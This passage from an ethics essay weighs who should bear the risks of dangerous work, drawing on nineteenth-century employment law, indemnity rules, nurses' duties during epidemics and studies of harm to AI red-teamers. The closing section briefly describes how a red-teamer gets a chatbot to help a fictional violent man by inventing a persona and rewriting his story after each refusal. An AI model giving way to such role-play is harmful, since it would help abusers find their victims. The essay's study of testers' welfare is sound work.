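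Ruth's case doesn't fit the distinction as neatly, because nobody else would have lost a job if she hadn't signed. Douglas (2017), in *Going above and beneath the call of duty*, agrees that Crozier's claim is stronger than the skier's, but his version of the distinction fits Ruth's case better. On his reading, people create harm when they bring it on themselves without preventing at least as much harm to others. Suppose Ruth's report lowers the probability of an attack that would kill 1,000 people by 0.1 percentage points. It then prevents one expected death, which surely outweighs the loss of a year's salary, so she hasn't created harm in this sense.

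Comparing amounts has a drawback, though. A man who runs into a burning house to save a stranger's hand, knowing that he will probably lose his own sight, may well suffer more harm than he prevents. By this test, he would be responsible for the difference. He may seem foolish, but he still has a better claim on the stranger than the skier has on anyone.

*Better in theory than in practise* (Björk, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) describes a narrower luck egalitarianism that leaves inequalities alone only if they come from imprudent choices. This might help Crozier too, depending on whether a choice that is bad for the chooser but good for others counts as imprudent. Philosophers still disagree about whether health systems should consider responsibility at all. *Responsibility and disrespect* (Ehlert and Björk, 2026), for example, replies to a recent defence of the idea.

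The repaired theory removes an objection to risk-sharing but doesn't show that anyone owes it. It gives Crozier only the same claim to a bed as his patients have. If the people he treated owe him something they don't owe each other, the reason must be what he did for them, which is a matter of reciprocity or fair play.

### A railway engineer's wages

American courts accepted the argument from pay in its strongest form in the nineteenth century. Nicholas Farwell drove passenger trains for the Boston and Worcester Rail Road for two dollars a day. On 30 October 1837 his engine derailed at a switch that a company switchman named Whitcomb had allegedly left in the wrong position. A wheel crushed Farwell's right hand. He sued the company, and both sides agreed to assume for the purposes of the case that Whitcomb had been careless.

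In *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842), Chief Justice Shaw held that Farwell could not recover from the company for an injury caused by a fellow worker, Whitcomb. A stranger whom Whitcomb injured in the course of his work could have recovered, but Farwell had a contract with the company. Shaw wrote that someone who takes a job for pay also takes on its ordinary dangers, and that "in legal presumption, the compensation is adjusted accordingly". He saw no reason to treat the carelessness of fellow workers differently from any other danger of the job.

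Shaw's argument rests mainly on the presumption that Farwell's wage included pay for danger. The only evidence about the wage was that it was the usual one for engineers and higher than that of machinists, Farwell's previous trade. The difference might have been for danger, but it might equally have been for skill, and Shaw had said earlier in the opinion that the company paid its workers according to their duties and the labour and skill required. However, Farwell could presumably have returned to his old trade, so he was freer to refuse the job than many workers of his time.

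Shaw also argued that his rule would make everyone safer, because people who work together can watch one another, report carelessness, and leave if the employer does nothing about it. He thought this would protect them better than a right to compensation from the employer. Farwell's lawyers replied that an engineer can't supervise a switchman further down the line. Shaw answered that courts would find it extremely difficult to say where one department ends and another begins, since men in a ropewalk can work on the same piece of cordage hundreds of feet apart. He added that the company's exemption rested on the contract, not on whether Farwell could watch Whitcomb.

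The agreed facts count against the safety argument. Whitcomb had worked for the company for years, and Farwell knew him as a careful and trustworthy man. Farwell would probably have had nothing to report even if he had watched Whitcomb every day. A company can do more than any single employee to guard against good workers' occasional mistakes, for example by fitting a signal that shows how the switch is set. It has less reason to pay for the signal if its workers bear the cost of accidents.

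Shaw left open whether the company would be liable if it was itself at fault, for instance by supplying a defective engine. In 1850 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court applied Shaw's rule in general terms to other workplaces in *Albro v. Agawam Canal Co*. In 1865 it confirmed in *Gilman v. Eastern Railroad* that employers are liable to their workers for their own negligence but not for that of fellow workers.

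### Paying without proof of fault

Legislatures eventually replaced much of this with insurance. New York's Workmen's Compensation Act of 1914 made employers pay for certain injuries at work whether or not anyone had been careless. According to an encyclopedia entry on *New York Central Railroad Company v. White*, the case that tested the law, payments depended on the worker's previous wages, loss of earning power, and the nature and length of the disability, and death benefits depended on the survivors' needs.

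Jacob White, a night watchman, died of an accidental injury he suffered while guarding tools and materials for a new railway station. His widow won an award from the state's compensation commission. The railway challenged the compensation law, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in *New York Central R.R. Co. v. White* (1917). According to Quimbee's brief of the case, *New York Central Railroad Co. v. White*, compensation under the act was the exclusive remedy, so in return for this security, workers gave up the option of suing their employer for more.

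Under the old rule, Farwell could recover only from Whitcomb, if from anyone, and a switchman was unlikely to have the money. Under the new rule, he could have recovered from his employer without accusing Whitcomb. Courts no longer had to guess whether a wage of two dollars a day included a premium for the risk of losing a hand, because the employer paid when a worker lost one. This arrangement is close to the pool that Helen and her fellow testers formed, except that the employer finances it.

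A no-fault payment can settle what is owed for a risk without righting a wrong. If the railway had known for months that the switch was broken and done nothing, Farwell would have had a complaint that a standard payment for his lost hand would not resolve. McConnell and Wilkinson would let people sue negligent parties separately from the compensation process, which seems better than using one payment for both purposes.

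Compensation laws of this kind also pay only for injury and death, but safety work can cause other losses. Ruth stands to lose her job, and the New York scheme would not have compensated her for that.

### Safe work and indemnity

An employer who pays fairly for a danger still has to reduce it where that is reasonable. Farwell had no complaint about the engine, the track or the design of the switch, and the decision against him would have been harder to justify if he had. Under *§ 2800* of the California Labor Code (1937), an employer must "in all cases" make good an employee's losses caused by the employer's own lack of ordinary care. The 2007 text of the California Code also rejects the two main parts of the Farwell rule when an employee is injured or killed, so the employer can't defend itself by showing that the employee accepted the risk or that a fellow worker was careless, and no contract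 can change this.

Employers who fail to reduce a risk also owe more to those who face it. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that if governments leave hospitals short of protective equipment through poor planning, they should fund incentives for the staff who work without it. The consultancy could have reduced Ruth's risk from an angry client by offering to send the report in the firm's name, asking a director to sign it, or having a lawyer check the wording first. If it did none of these, it was partly responsible for her exposure and should bear more of the loss. The psychological harm that testing can do to evaluators also depends partly on how the employer organises the work.

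The law often gives workers an indemnity for losses that remain. California's *Labor Code section 2802* requires employers to cover all necessary expenses and losses that employees incur in direct consequence of doing their jobs or obeying directions. This applies even to unlawful directions, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful. Suppose a red-teamer's manager tells her to break into a client's computer system, and she reasonably believes the client has agreed. If the client hasn't agreed and sues her, her employer must cover her necessary losses. If she knew the client had refused permission, her employer doesn't have to cover them. *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions*, a guide by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, says that for more than sixty years after 1937, lawsuits under this section were mostly about losses that a third party had caused.

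The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, covers the relationship between principals and agents, which includes employment. An agent agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. Section 8.14 requires the principal to honour any indemnity in their contract. Unless they have agreed otherwise, the principal must also repay certain payments that the agent makes with authority or for the principal's benefit, and cover any other loss that the principal should "fairly" bear, given their relationship.

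Mississippi adopted this rule in a dispute about life insurance. Steve McCraw sold a policy for General American, and the customer later sued him and the company for fraud and other claims. The company refused to defend him, so he brought a claim against it. The state's previous rule would have required him to show that the company had authorised his actions and that he had successfully defended the customer's lawsuit. In *General American Life Insurance Company v. Stephen McCraw* (2007), the Supreme Court of Mississippi replaced that test with section 8.14 and sent the case back for a jury to decide whether the company should fairly bear his loss.

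The word "fairly" brings the law close to the moral question, but the court limited what McCraw could recover. He said he had spent $44,156.95 on lawyers, and he could recover whatever part of that the jury accepted. He could not recover anything for emotional distress, and he got no punitive damages for the company's refusal. The court also noted that a principal need not cover losses that come solely from the agent's wrongful acts.

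If the client sued Ruth over her report, the consultancy would have to pay for her defence under either rule, as long as she had been doing her job. An ordinary indemnity is worst at covering dismissal, the risk that worries her most. The consultancy would be causing that loss by its own decision, and a court would more naturally ask whether it had the right to dismiss her than whether it should reimburse her.

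### Loyalty, secrets and dependence

Employment gives participants obligations as well as these protections. Kleinberger (2011) notes in a textbook on agency law that an agent owes the principal loyalty and that the principal has certain obligations to indemnify the agent. This looks like a fair exchange, because someone who gives up the freedom to pursue her own interests at work should not also have to pay for the work's accidents.

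The Restatement forbids agents to pass on confidential information for their own purposes or a third party's. Lumen Learning's business law textbook adds that agents may not use such information after they resign. If Ruth loses her job over a confidential report, she may therefore be unable to tell the next employer why, or to tell the public what she did for it, and people who never hear what she did can't do anything for her in return. Whistleblower statutes and exit agreements can loosen or tighten these limits, but an employer can also loosen them considerably by itself. Under the Restatement, conduct that would otherwise breach the duty of confidentiality is allowed if the principal has consented to it in good time, and the consent can cover a specified type of act. When the consultancy hires evaluators, it could agree that they may describe their findings to a regulator and tell future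 employers that they left after a dispute about a safety report.

Agents must also obey lawful instructions, which lets an employer decide who bears the risk. Even if the four evaluators agreed to draw lots, the head of the firm could tell the newest of them to sign. An employer that uses this power takes on a responsibility that colleagues would otherwise share, because it has replaced their arrangement with its own. But Ruth's colleagues would not have to obey an unlawful instruction, such as one from the consultancy to lie in court about the tests.

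Dependence on the employer is a more serious problem than any of these duties. A hospital doesn't want its nurses to catch diseases on the ward and has some interest in their recovery, but the consultancy could save its largest account by dismissing Ruth. The firm that would owe her compensation would also decide whether she suffers the loss, know most of the relevant facts and control the money. As far as the judgment shows, McCraw's company had no wish to harm him, yet he still had to sue it to find out whether it would pay his lawyers. Evaluators would be safer if someone else held the money, such as an insurer or a fund the consultancy had already paid into.

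### Employees, contractors, volunteers and managers

Much of a worker's legal protection depends on their employment status. The Restatement counts agents as employees if the principal controls, or has the right to control, how they do their work. The Colorado Judicial Branch, in notes to its jury instructions, describes an independent contractor as someone whose physical activities the employer does not control. Control also matters morally because whoever controls how people work also controls much of the danger they face. The table sets out what each group can fairly expect.

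| Status | What the party they work for owes them | Where this tends to fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Safe work, insurance against injury, and indemnity for losses in doing the job | The employer may cause the loss itself, by dismissing them |
| Contractor | What the contract promises, and more if the client controls how they work | People with little bargaining power get neither a premium nor an indemnity |
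| Invited volunteer | Safe work and indemnity, since no wage has paid for the risk | Often nobody has written down the terms |
| Manager | The same as any other employee | Their salary may already pay for some of the risk |

Contractors differ in how much control they have over their pay and work. A well-known chemist who quotes her own fee for testing a model can charge extra for the risk of a lawsuit, and if she forgets to, that is mostly her own responsibility. A tester who does piecework at a rate set by an online platform has no such opportunity. Section 2802 applies to employees, so contractors generally need an indemnity in their contracts, though some who act on a client's behalf and under its control may be agents with a claim under section 8.14. If a developer tells contractors which material to read, for how long and by when, it should protect them as it would its own staff, whatever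 the contract calls them.

Volunteers are the clearest case of consent without payment, so a developer cannot say that their wages covered the risk. Volunteers sometimes do intend to bear the risk as a gift, but someone who gives a weekend's work has not necessarily offered to pay for a lawsuit as well. In law, agency depends on agreement and control rather than pay, so a developer may owe an indemnity to an invited volunteer who follows its directions, much as it does to an employee. An outsider who tests a model without asking has no such relationship with the developer. But if the developer uses the outsider's findings, it has knowingly accepted a benefit and owes something in return, at least a promise not to sue.

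Managers are owed protection as employees, and they also owe protection to others on the employer's behalf. Shaw described a railway superintendent as the company's "immediate representative and managing agent", because a corporation can be careful or careless only through people. The head of evaluation at the consultancy should tell staff honestly how likely a client is to retaliate, and should not keep giving the dangerous reports to whoever finds it hardest to say no. She is probably paid partly for taking responsibility, which is a good reason for her to sign the most contentious reports herself, at least when she understands the findings well enough to defend them. If she backs Ruth against the client and the directors dismiss them both, she has run a risk too, and the evaluators she protected owe her the same support they owe one another.

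### What remains between colleagues

If the consultancy replaces Ruth's salary in full, the other three owe her no part of it, unless they promised her something extra. Fair hazard pay can also change whether they wronged her by refusing to sign. Suppose the consultancy had offered $40,000 to whoever signed and guaranteed that refusing would have no consequences. If Ruth had gladly accepted, her colleagues would have left her with a risk she had chosen to take for pay, whereas without the offer they simply left her with it.

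Their duty to be careful doesn't shrink in the same way. Employers are liable for harm that employees wrongfully cause to others in the course of their work, but a switchman still had to check his switches. Each railway worker's safety depended on the others, as Shaw said, even if he drew the wrong conclusion about who should pay. An evaluator who carelessly copies the wrong results into Ruth's report has exposed her to a lawsuit, and the firm's insurance doesn't excuse him.

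It is less clear that Whitcomb should pay for the damage. He was a careful man who was thought to have made one mistake, and it would have been harsh to make him support Farwell for life out of a switchman's wages while the company that profited from both men's work paid nothing. But if he did leave the switch in the wrong position, he owed it to Farwell to admit it. He might have been the only person who knew for certain, and without his word a court might have blamed Farwell for the accident, as the company did.

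Ruth's colleagues still owe her honest testimony when an employer pays, and it matters most when the employer would rather not pay. They can speak up inside the firm without breaking any confidence. Keeping someone company is harder to put in a contract. Kirsch reports that surveys of health workers have found that people are more willing to work in a disaster if they feel safe, if someone is looking after their families, and if they know that their colleagues will be there too. An employer can pay for safety and family care, but the colleagues themselves have to turn up.

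## What follows when some do not bear their share

People don't always do what they agree they owe each other. Suppose a nurse arrives for a night shift on an infectious ward and finds that the hospital has run out of respirator masks and that the colleague who should be working with her has stayed at home. The hospital's failure makes her work more dangerous, and her colleague's absence gives her more of it to do. She has to decide whether she may stop, and whether she must do her colleague's share as well as her own.

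### Working without protection

Schuklenk (2020) argues in *Health Care Professionals Are Under No Ethical Obligation to Treat COVID-19 Patients* that doctors and nurses without proper protective equipment may refuse to treat infected patients. By then, more than 60 doctors in Italy had died after treating people with the disease.

The early years of HIV seem to count against Schuklenk. Infection then meant certain death, but professional bodies in most countries still declared that doctors had to treat, whereas COVID-19 kills only a small proportion of those who catch it. He replies that doctors who had the right equipment and took the usual precautions were very unlikely to catch HIV. A doctor's risk of dying is the chance of infection multiplied by the chance that an infection is fatal. If precautions cut the chance of catching HIV to, say, one in 10,000, the risk of death was also one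 in 10,000. McConnell and Wilkinson's assumptions about frontline staff imply a risk of 12 in 10,000 for COVID-19, so it can be more dangerous to treat than HIV was, even though it kills a smaller proportion of those infected.

Schuklenk also thinks it matters why the equipment was missing. If a natural event had caused the shortage, he would expect doctors to accept somewhat more risk. But voters in rich countries had repeatedly chosen governments that cut taxes and ran hospitals as cheaply as possible, and he sees no reason for staff to risk their health to make up for that.

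This part of his argument is weaker. If one hospital lost its masks in a flood and another never bought any, the nurses at both face the same danger and their patients need the same care. The nurses at the second hospital have a much stronger complaint against their managers and the government, and they might force someone to buy masks by refusing to work. But a patient there may not be to blame for the shortage. She may be a child who has never voted, or someone who has always voted for higher taxes. The cause of the shortage determines who should pay for it, but whether a nurse may refuse to work depends mostly on how dangerous the work is and what will happen to the patient.

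Giubilini and Savulescu describe another position, on which health workers must accept the extra risk that normally comes with a dangerous infectious disease, but not the further risk that comes from missing equipment. If treating a patient carries a 1% chance of infection with a mask and a 5% chance without one, the duty covers only the first percentage point. That seems a fair way to divide the responsibility, but a nurse without a mask must either take the whole 5% risk or not treat the patient.

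### Refusing only the affected tasks

Johnson and Butcher (2020), in *Doctors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, argue that when others haven't met their obligations to doctors, doctors may refuse specific tasks, as long as the refusal is proportionate to what is missing. Their example is an emergency doctor who has a fluid-resistant surgical mask but not an FFP3 respirator, which gives better protection against airborne particles. The doctor may refuse to intubate a patient, because that procedure requires the respirator, but may not refuse all treatment. The rule also applies to patients without COVID-19. A surgeon may refuse to operate if a shortage of gowns would increase the surgeon's risk of catching a virus from the patient's blood.

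Britain's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, gave them less freedom to refuse treatment. It told them not to turn patients away because of the risk, but to take every available step to reduce it before treating anyone, including raising concerns with their employer. Johnson and Butcher object that this leaves the hardest decision to individual doctors, whom employers can easily pressure. Colorado's crisis standards of 2020, which Bioethics Today's *Just Say No* quotes, avoided that problem by barring anyone without adequate equipment from performing intubation or cardiopulmonary resuscitation, so junior doctors didn't have to argue the point with a manager during an emergency.

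A similar rule would work for Ruth. If the consultancy withdrew a promise to pay for her legal defence, she could refuse to put her name on the report, since that is what might get her sued, but she would still have to tell the other evaluators what she had found.

Johnson and Butcher list nine obligations that others owe doctors at a minimum. Four concern the doctors' work: indemnity insurance and suitable licensing; protective equipment, training and supervision; sustainable hours with enough rest; and help with childcare, other caring responsibilities and transport. Three apply to doctors who fall ill: tests ahead of other people in the community, though not ahead of hospital patients; the best available medical care; and enough sick pay for illness or burnout from the job. The last two are to acknowledge what doctors did, which includes not scapegoating them, and to provide mental health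 support and leave after the pandemic.

A list like this is useful because a doctor can hardly show that an employer has broken an obligation nobody wrote down. But the rule about refusing tasks doesn't fit all nine obligations equally. A doctor without indemnity can refuse to work outside her specialty, and one who hasn't slept can refuse another shift. If a doctor hasn't been promised leave next year, it is hard to say which task she could refuse on that ground. She may well be owed the leave, but she would have to pursue it another way, such as through a union. The "best available medical care" is also contentious, because Johnson and Butcher think it could include some priority for intensive care, and Fenton's objection to priority for ventilators applies to that too.

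### Protecting people before anyone is hurt

A hospital has usually missed several chances to prevent the problem by the time a doctor has to refuse a task. Millar and Hsu (2016), in *Can Healthcare Workers Reasonably Question the Duty to Care*, describe a man who came to a London emergency department in 2015, during the West African Ebola epidemic. He had a fever after a work trip to Kenya and Nigeria. Several staff, including porters and cleaners, refused to enter areas he had passed through. Nobody identified the right protective equipment until senior staff got involved, and finding a junior doctor and a nurse to assess him took some time. Specialists thought Ebola unlikely but wanted to test for it, and the hospital spent several more hours arranging laboratories and couriers. Someone noticed six hours after his admission that he had left.

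The hospital had a written policy for suspected Ebola, but most of the staff didn't know the details and had received no formal training. Millar and Hsu argue for "proactive reciprocity", which means that institutions should look for risks to their staff and reduce them before people fall ill. British hospitals had to report the infections that patients caught in their care, and faced penalties for missing targets, but they didn't have to count the infections that staff caught. Yet one estimate for autumn 2014 put the risk of Ebola among health workers in West Africa at 8,285 per 100,000, about a hundred times the risk for other people there (80.4 per 100,000). Millar and Hsu suggest compulsory reporting of staff infections and vaccination rates, which would at least show managers where the danger is.

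Acting early matters most when a late remedy would do little good. A hospital can pay January's overtime in March, with interest, but a respirator that arrives after a nurse has caught the disease is no use to her. Early action also lets staff object while they can still do so without endangering patients. If a nurse learns in October that she hasn't had the training to treat Ebola patients, she can refuse to join the team that receives them, and the hospital has time to train her or find someone else. If she finds out when a feverish man is already in the waiting room, her refusal harms him.

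Hospitals also have a selfish reason to prepare. *Duty to treat and perceived risk of contagion during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey of Norwegian physicians, found a link between scarce protective equipment and weaker support for the duty to treat. The survey can't show that the shortages changed anyone's mind, but a hospital would be unwise to count on staff it hasn't equipped. Millar and Hsu go further and question whether health workers have a duty to care while institutions react instead of preparing. Their challenge is too broad unless it is limited to the tasks affected, because a badly prepared Ebola team doesn't justify turning away a patient with a broken wrist.

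### Applause instead of payment

Praising people for taking risks can make it harder to notice that nobody has given them what they are owed in return. In spring 2020, people across Britain clapped for health workers every week, and the *Mirror* newspaper campaigned to give them all medals. Cox (2020), in *‘Healthcare Heroes’*, warns that calling health workers heroes stifles discussion of how much risk they have to accept and leaves out what society owes them in return. The label may also harm them psychologically by implying that they all have to be heroic.

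Calling a nurse a hero causes trouble partly because it implies that her work is a gift, beyond what duty requires, and people usually answer gifts with thanks. A hero should also be free to stop at any time, but a nurse whose neighbours are clapping on their doorsteps will find it hard to tell them she isn't going in tomorrow. She may end up without that freedom and without the claims she would have if she were doing a duty.

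None of the British health and social care staff interviewed for *What support do frontline workers want?* welcomed the talk of heroes, and many felt that it distracted from debates about pay and protection. In *Beyond Duty*, Lipworth (2020) reports that some workers thought this talk let politicians and the public ease their guilt. Schuklenk describes the British prime minister and chancellor applauding outside 10 Downing Street, and blames their government's austerity for making the heroism necessary.

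Praise is not wrong in itself, and acknowledgement is one of Johnson and Butcher's nine obligations. Cox's shorter article, *Why praising healthcare workers as 'heroic' is not the best way to support them* (2020), suggests that the public can also support efforts to supply protective equipment, follow the rules on distancing, pay taxes and vote for governments that fund the health service properly, and hold the government to account for its mistakes. Most of these require some sacrifice from the public or make the work less dangerous. A minute of clapping requires almost no sacrifice, so under Becker's test of equal marginal sacrifice it can't be a proportional return for risking one's life. A consultancy that gave Ruth an award for integrity and then refused to pay her lawyer would also be substituting praise for a proportional return, whether by mistake or to deceive.

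### Doing someone else's share

Suppose five nurses have to cover 100 night shifts on a ward over one winter, and each owes 20. If one nurse works none of hers and the other four work only what they originally owed, nobody is on duty for 20 nights. To cover every night, the four have to work 25 shifts each.

The philosopher Liam Murphy thinks the four nurses may stop at 20. On his view, the duty to help belongs to the group, and each member owes only what they would have to do if everyone complied. The four have done nothing wrong, and it seems unfair that they should have to work more because someone else shirked. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, notes that Murphy holds this view even when lives are at stake. If two adults could each save one of two drowning children and one adult walks away, Murphy thinks the other has no duty to save the second child, however easily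 she could.

Zofia Stemplowska, who defends a duty to do more, uses an example whose main idea she credits to the philosopher Victor Tadros. Ten children are drowning and ten adults could each save one, but one adult saves all ten without any sacrifice. If shares were fixed, the other nine adults would each still owe a rescue, which is absurd. Stemplowska concludes that what people must do depends on what remains to be done. The example shows that a share can shrink, but Murphy could accept that and treat 20 as a maximum. The pond with two children is a better test. His answer there is very hard to accept, because the second child needs help as badly as the first and the adult can give it just as easily.

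Anja Karnein explains how the extra work can be both unfair and obligatory. She separates what people owe to those in need from what they owe to one another. The patients can demand care from the four nurses on all 100 nights. Each of the four then has a claim against the fifth for the 5 shifts she worked beyond those she originally owed, and together these claims equal the 20 shifts he missed. Finley agrees that people who default wrong both those they should have helped and those who had to do the work for them.

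David Miller's position lies between Murphy's and Karnein's. He thinks that the missing 20 shifts remain the fifth nurse's responsibility and that nobody may force the other four to do them, but that the four still have a humanitarian obligation to do more. So the hospital could order each of them to work 20 shifts but could only ask them to work 5 more. Stemplowska thinks it could order those 5 as well, but only in cases of dire need. She doesn't think that lecturers must mark an absent colleague's exams, or that parents must do other people's share of tidying up after a school event.

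The other nurses have a claim against the fifth for the added risk as well as their time because, as Reid pointed out, a risk that one person refuses usually falls on someone else. If each shift carries a 0.5% chance of infection, five extra shifts raise a nurse's chance over the winter from about 9.5% to 11.8%. The fifth nurse can't undo that risk, but he can work five of each colleague's shifts in the spring. If one of them caught the disease on an extra shift, he would owe her much more.

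A participant's absence is sometimes someone else's fault. If the fifth nurse stayed away because the hospital had no respirator that fitted her, the other four would still have 20 extra nights to cover, but their claim would be against the hospital. Johnson and Butcher accept that refusals put a heavier burden on colleagues, especially young doctors without children. They don't think this justifies pressuring every doctor into work that is unacceptably dangerous for them.

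### Defaulters who get away with it

L. Jonathan Cohen, another philosopher, worried that a duty to take up the slack would encourage people to default. The fifth nurse can stay at home knowing that someone else will look after the patients. Finley replies that the nurse still does wrong by staying at home, but has no answer if the worry is only about psychology. The four nurses' claims against him do remove the temptation, provided they can collect. If they have only an even chance of collecting 20 shifts, he can expect to repay 10 and avoid the other 10. To remove the temptation then, they would have to make him work 40 shifts whenever they succeeded.

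The others' duty to do more must also have a limit. *The limits of nonideal duties* defends fair shares partly because philosophers who favour taking up the slack tend not to say where that duty ends. Suppose nobody can reasonably work more than 25 nights. If two of the five nurses stay at home, the other three work 25 nights each, and 25 nights go uncovered.

Each absent nurse can argue that his own absence added nothing to the work of the three who stayed. If he alone had come back, four nurses would have had to cover 100 nights, or 25 each, which is what the three worked without him. Finley discusses a similar case, in which three people could save six drowning children but two of the three do nothing. He holds that both are to blame for the third rescuer's extra work, because neither was willing to help and their combined unwillingness caused it. That seems right, since otherwise people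 could escape blame by defaulting in pairs. The three nurses have worked 15 extra shifts between them, and the simplest solution is for each absent nurse to owe half of those. The patients have a separate complaint about the 25 nights when nobody came.

### When stopping would hurt outsiders

When a hospital fails to buy masks or some staff miss shifts, the patients are not at fault, but they may die if the other staff stop working, so the reason for stopping matters. If a landlord doesn't pay a builder, the builder may stop work, but he may not remove the stairs while tenants are living on the top floor. A nurse who walks out mid-shift because the hospital owes her overtime is like a builder who removes the stairs, because she uses people who owe her nothing to collect a debt from someone else. Danger is a better reason to stop, because it can excuse someone from helping even people who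 have done nothing wrong.

How much danger justifies a refusal depends partly on what will happen to the patient. Suppose that intubating without a respirator gives a doctor a one in 2,000 chance of dying. She can refuse if a properly equipped colleague will arrive in ten minutes. If nobody else is coming and the patient will die without the procedure, that risk is a much weaker reason to refuse, though a risk of one in 20 would still be a good one. Johnson and Butcher's rule compares the refusal with what the doctor hasn't received, but it should also consider the refusal's effect on the patient. Lipworth noted in 2020 that hardly anyone had systematically examined the harms and benefits of withdrawing from different kinds of care. She also suggested that health workers who withdraw from patients could help to manage the epidemic in other ways.

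Whether the others must do more also depends on who would suffer if they didn't. Suppose five farmers each owe 20 metres of a flood wall, and one refuses to build. If the gap would flood only his own field, the other four can stop after their 20 metres, because he can hardly complain. If it would flood a village whose people had no part in the agreement, the four should build 25 metres each and charge him for the extra work. Murphy would let them stop at 20 metres in either case. Miller would say that they ought to help the village but that nobody may force them to. If the river is already rising, it seems better to let the mayor force them, as long as they can manage another five metres each. The nurse on the night shift is in the same position as the farmers when the gap threatens the village. Until someone relieves her, she should look after her colleague's patients as well as she safely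 can, and claim the time back from him afterwards.

Stemplowska would go further and let even the fifth farmer force the others to finish the wall, if he still refused to build and they would otherwise leave the gap. They would then have two complaints against him, one for the extra work and one for presuming to force it on them when he refused to do it himself. But they would not be permitted to resist him if the villagers would suffer as a result.

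Doing more than one's share helps only when others can fill the gap the defaulter leaves, and an AI developer that pauses alone can't make up for rivals that don't pause. Even where the others can fill the gap, they needn't tolerate the same defaulter every year. They can stop lending the fifth farmer their machinery, refuse to help with his harvest or take him to court, none of which would flood the village.

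## What is owed to red-teamers and safety researchers

People who test AI systems can work without protection, but this is harder to notice than a shortage of masks on a hospital ward because the main danger to testers is psychological.

Suppose a red-teamer wants to find out whether a chatbot would help a violent man track down his former wife. If she asks directly, it will probably refuse, so she invents the man. She gives him a grievance, writes in his voice, and changes his story each time the chatbot refuses. If it produces a plan, she has to read it, judge how dangerous it is, and record how she got it before starting again with another character.

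Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this "interactional labor" in *When Testing AI Tests Us*. Content moderators, who decide whether posts break a social media platform's rules, see terrible things that other people have made, but red-teamers help to make them by acting out the malicious role. Pendse and colleagues argue that this can cause moral injury, the guilt or shame people feel after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Safety researchers who study such attacks often read the same material, and those outside AI companies can also lose access to the models they study.

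### How harmful the work is

Few studies have looked at professional red-teamers. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who work with harmful content and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023. Most were moderators or data labellers, and only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming. One tester described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people talk there. *AURA* found that the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves for making a model produce something harmful.

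Other results were less alarming. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare across the whole survey. The red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on such content, while most respondents spent 30 to 40. When Zhang and colleagues later presented eleven problems to 14 workers, moral injury was among the three they were least inclined to recognise. But only one of the 14 identified as an AI tester, so the group's view may not apply to red-teamers.

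*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured distress before and after red-teaming in 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that employers often look down on. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express contempt for people like them. Distress rose on average by slightly more than the standard deviation of the individual changes, a large effect. Self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame, or accepting the insults as true. Yet 14 of the 20 thought the session was too short, and most said they would take part again.

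The experiment had no control group and measured distress only immediately afterwards, so it can't show how long the effect lasts or how much of it comes from acting the part. But the researchers had made the conditions unusually safe by turning away seven applicants with symptoms of trauma and having people trained in counselling psychology watch for signs of distress. Enthusiasm also doesn't prove that the work is harmless, since a developer that asked only whether these testers wanted to come back would have missed the five who needed help.

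There is more evidence about content moderators. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2024), in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, gave 188 moderators a ten-question measure of psychological distress. Only 6.9% scored in the healthy range, and 34.6% had moderate to severe distress. Pendse and colleagues report that 93.1% had moderate to severe distress, but that figure covers everyone outside the healthy range, including about 40% of the sample who scored below the usual threshold for a clinical problem.

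Spence and colleagues found their moderators through professional networks and social media, which may have attracted people who were struggling. A later survey of a single company is useful here because 80% of its moderators responded. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025), Spence and DeMarco again found high rates of moderate to severe distress. They put the range across the two surveys at 25–33%, compared with 17.2% in a study of students. In both surveys, moderators who saw distressing content every day were worse off than those who saw it least often.

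In the first survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer significant once Spence and colleagues controlled for whether moderators had supportive colleagues, heard how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. A survey at one point in time can't show what caused what, since a distressed person may find colleagues less supportive. But an employer can influence all three factors.

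The most favourable result comes from the AI developer Anthropic. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 crowdworkers to attack Anthropic's models, and reported low levels of negative emotion in an optional well-being survey. Anthropic sent the survey to people who read and rated conversations written by others, although Pendse and colleagues treat the result as a finding about red-teamers. These reviewers could preview and skip conversations, and shared a chat channel with one another and the research staff. The survey suggests that well-protected reviewers can enjoy the work, but it doesn't show how the people who wrote the attacks felt.

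Pendse and colleagues also draw on research into people who take an active part in violence. American veterans who had killed someone in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. But red-teamers know they aren't hurting anyone, so the closest comparison is an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. They showed signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real, and weaker signs when she communicated only by text. That supports the idea that pretending to hurt someone can be stressful, but much red-teaming takes place in text, and stress during an experiment isn't lasting injury.

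The work clearly harms some people, but nobody knows how many or for how long. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found little agreement even on what researchers should measure. This is a poor reason to delay when many precautions are cheap. The uncertainty also makes it hard for a developer to argue that testers' pay already covers the risk.

### What would protect them

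Some protections reduce a tester's exposure, others spread it among more people, and others make up for harm that has already happened. Pendse and colleagues recommend many of these protections by analogy with other professions, without testing them on red-teamers.

Testers can reduce their own exposure in some ways. Actors use "de-roling" exercises to separate themselves from a character, such as thinking of the character as another person. Some journalists who handle violent images imagine putting on a raincoat before they start. They also treat the images like radiation, which is safe only up to a certain dose, and watch for their own warning signs, such as drinking more or missing deadlines. These habits may well help, but they cost the developer nothing, and a tester has reason to be suspicious if they are the only protection offered.

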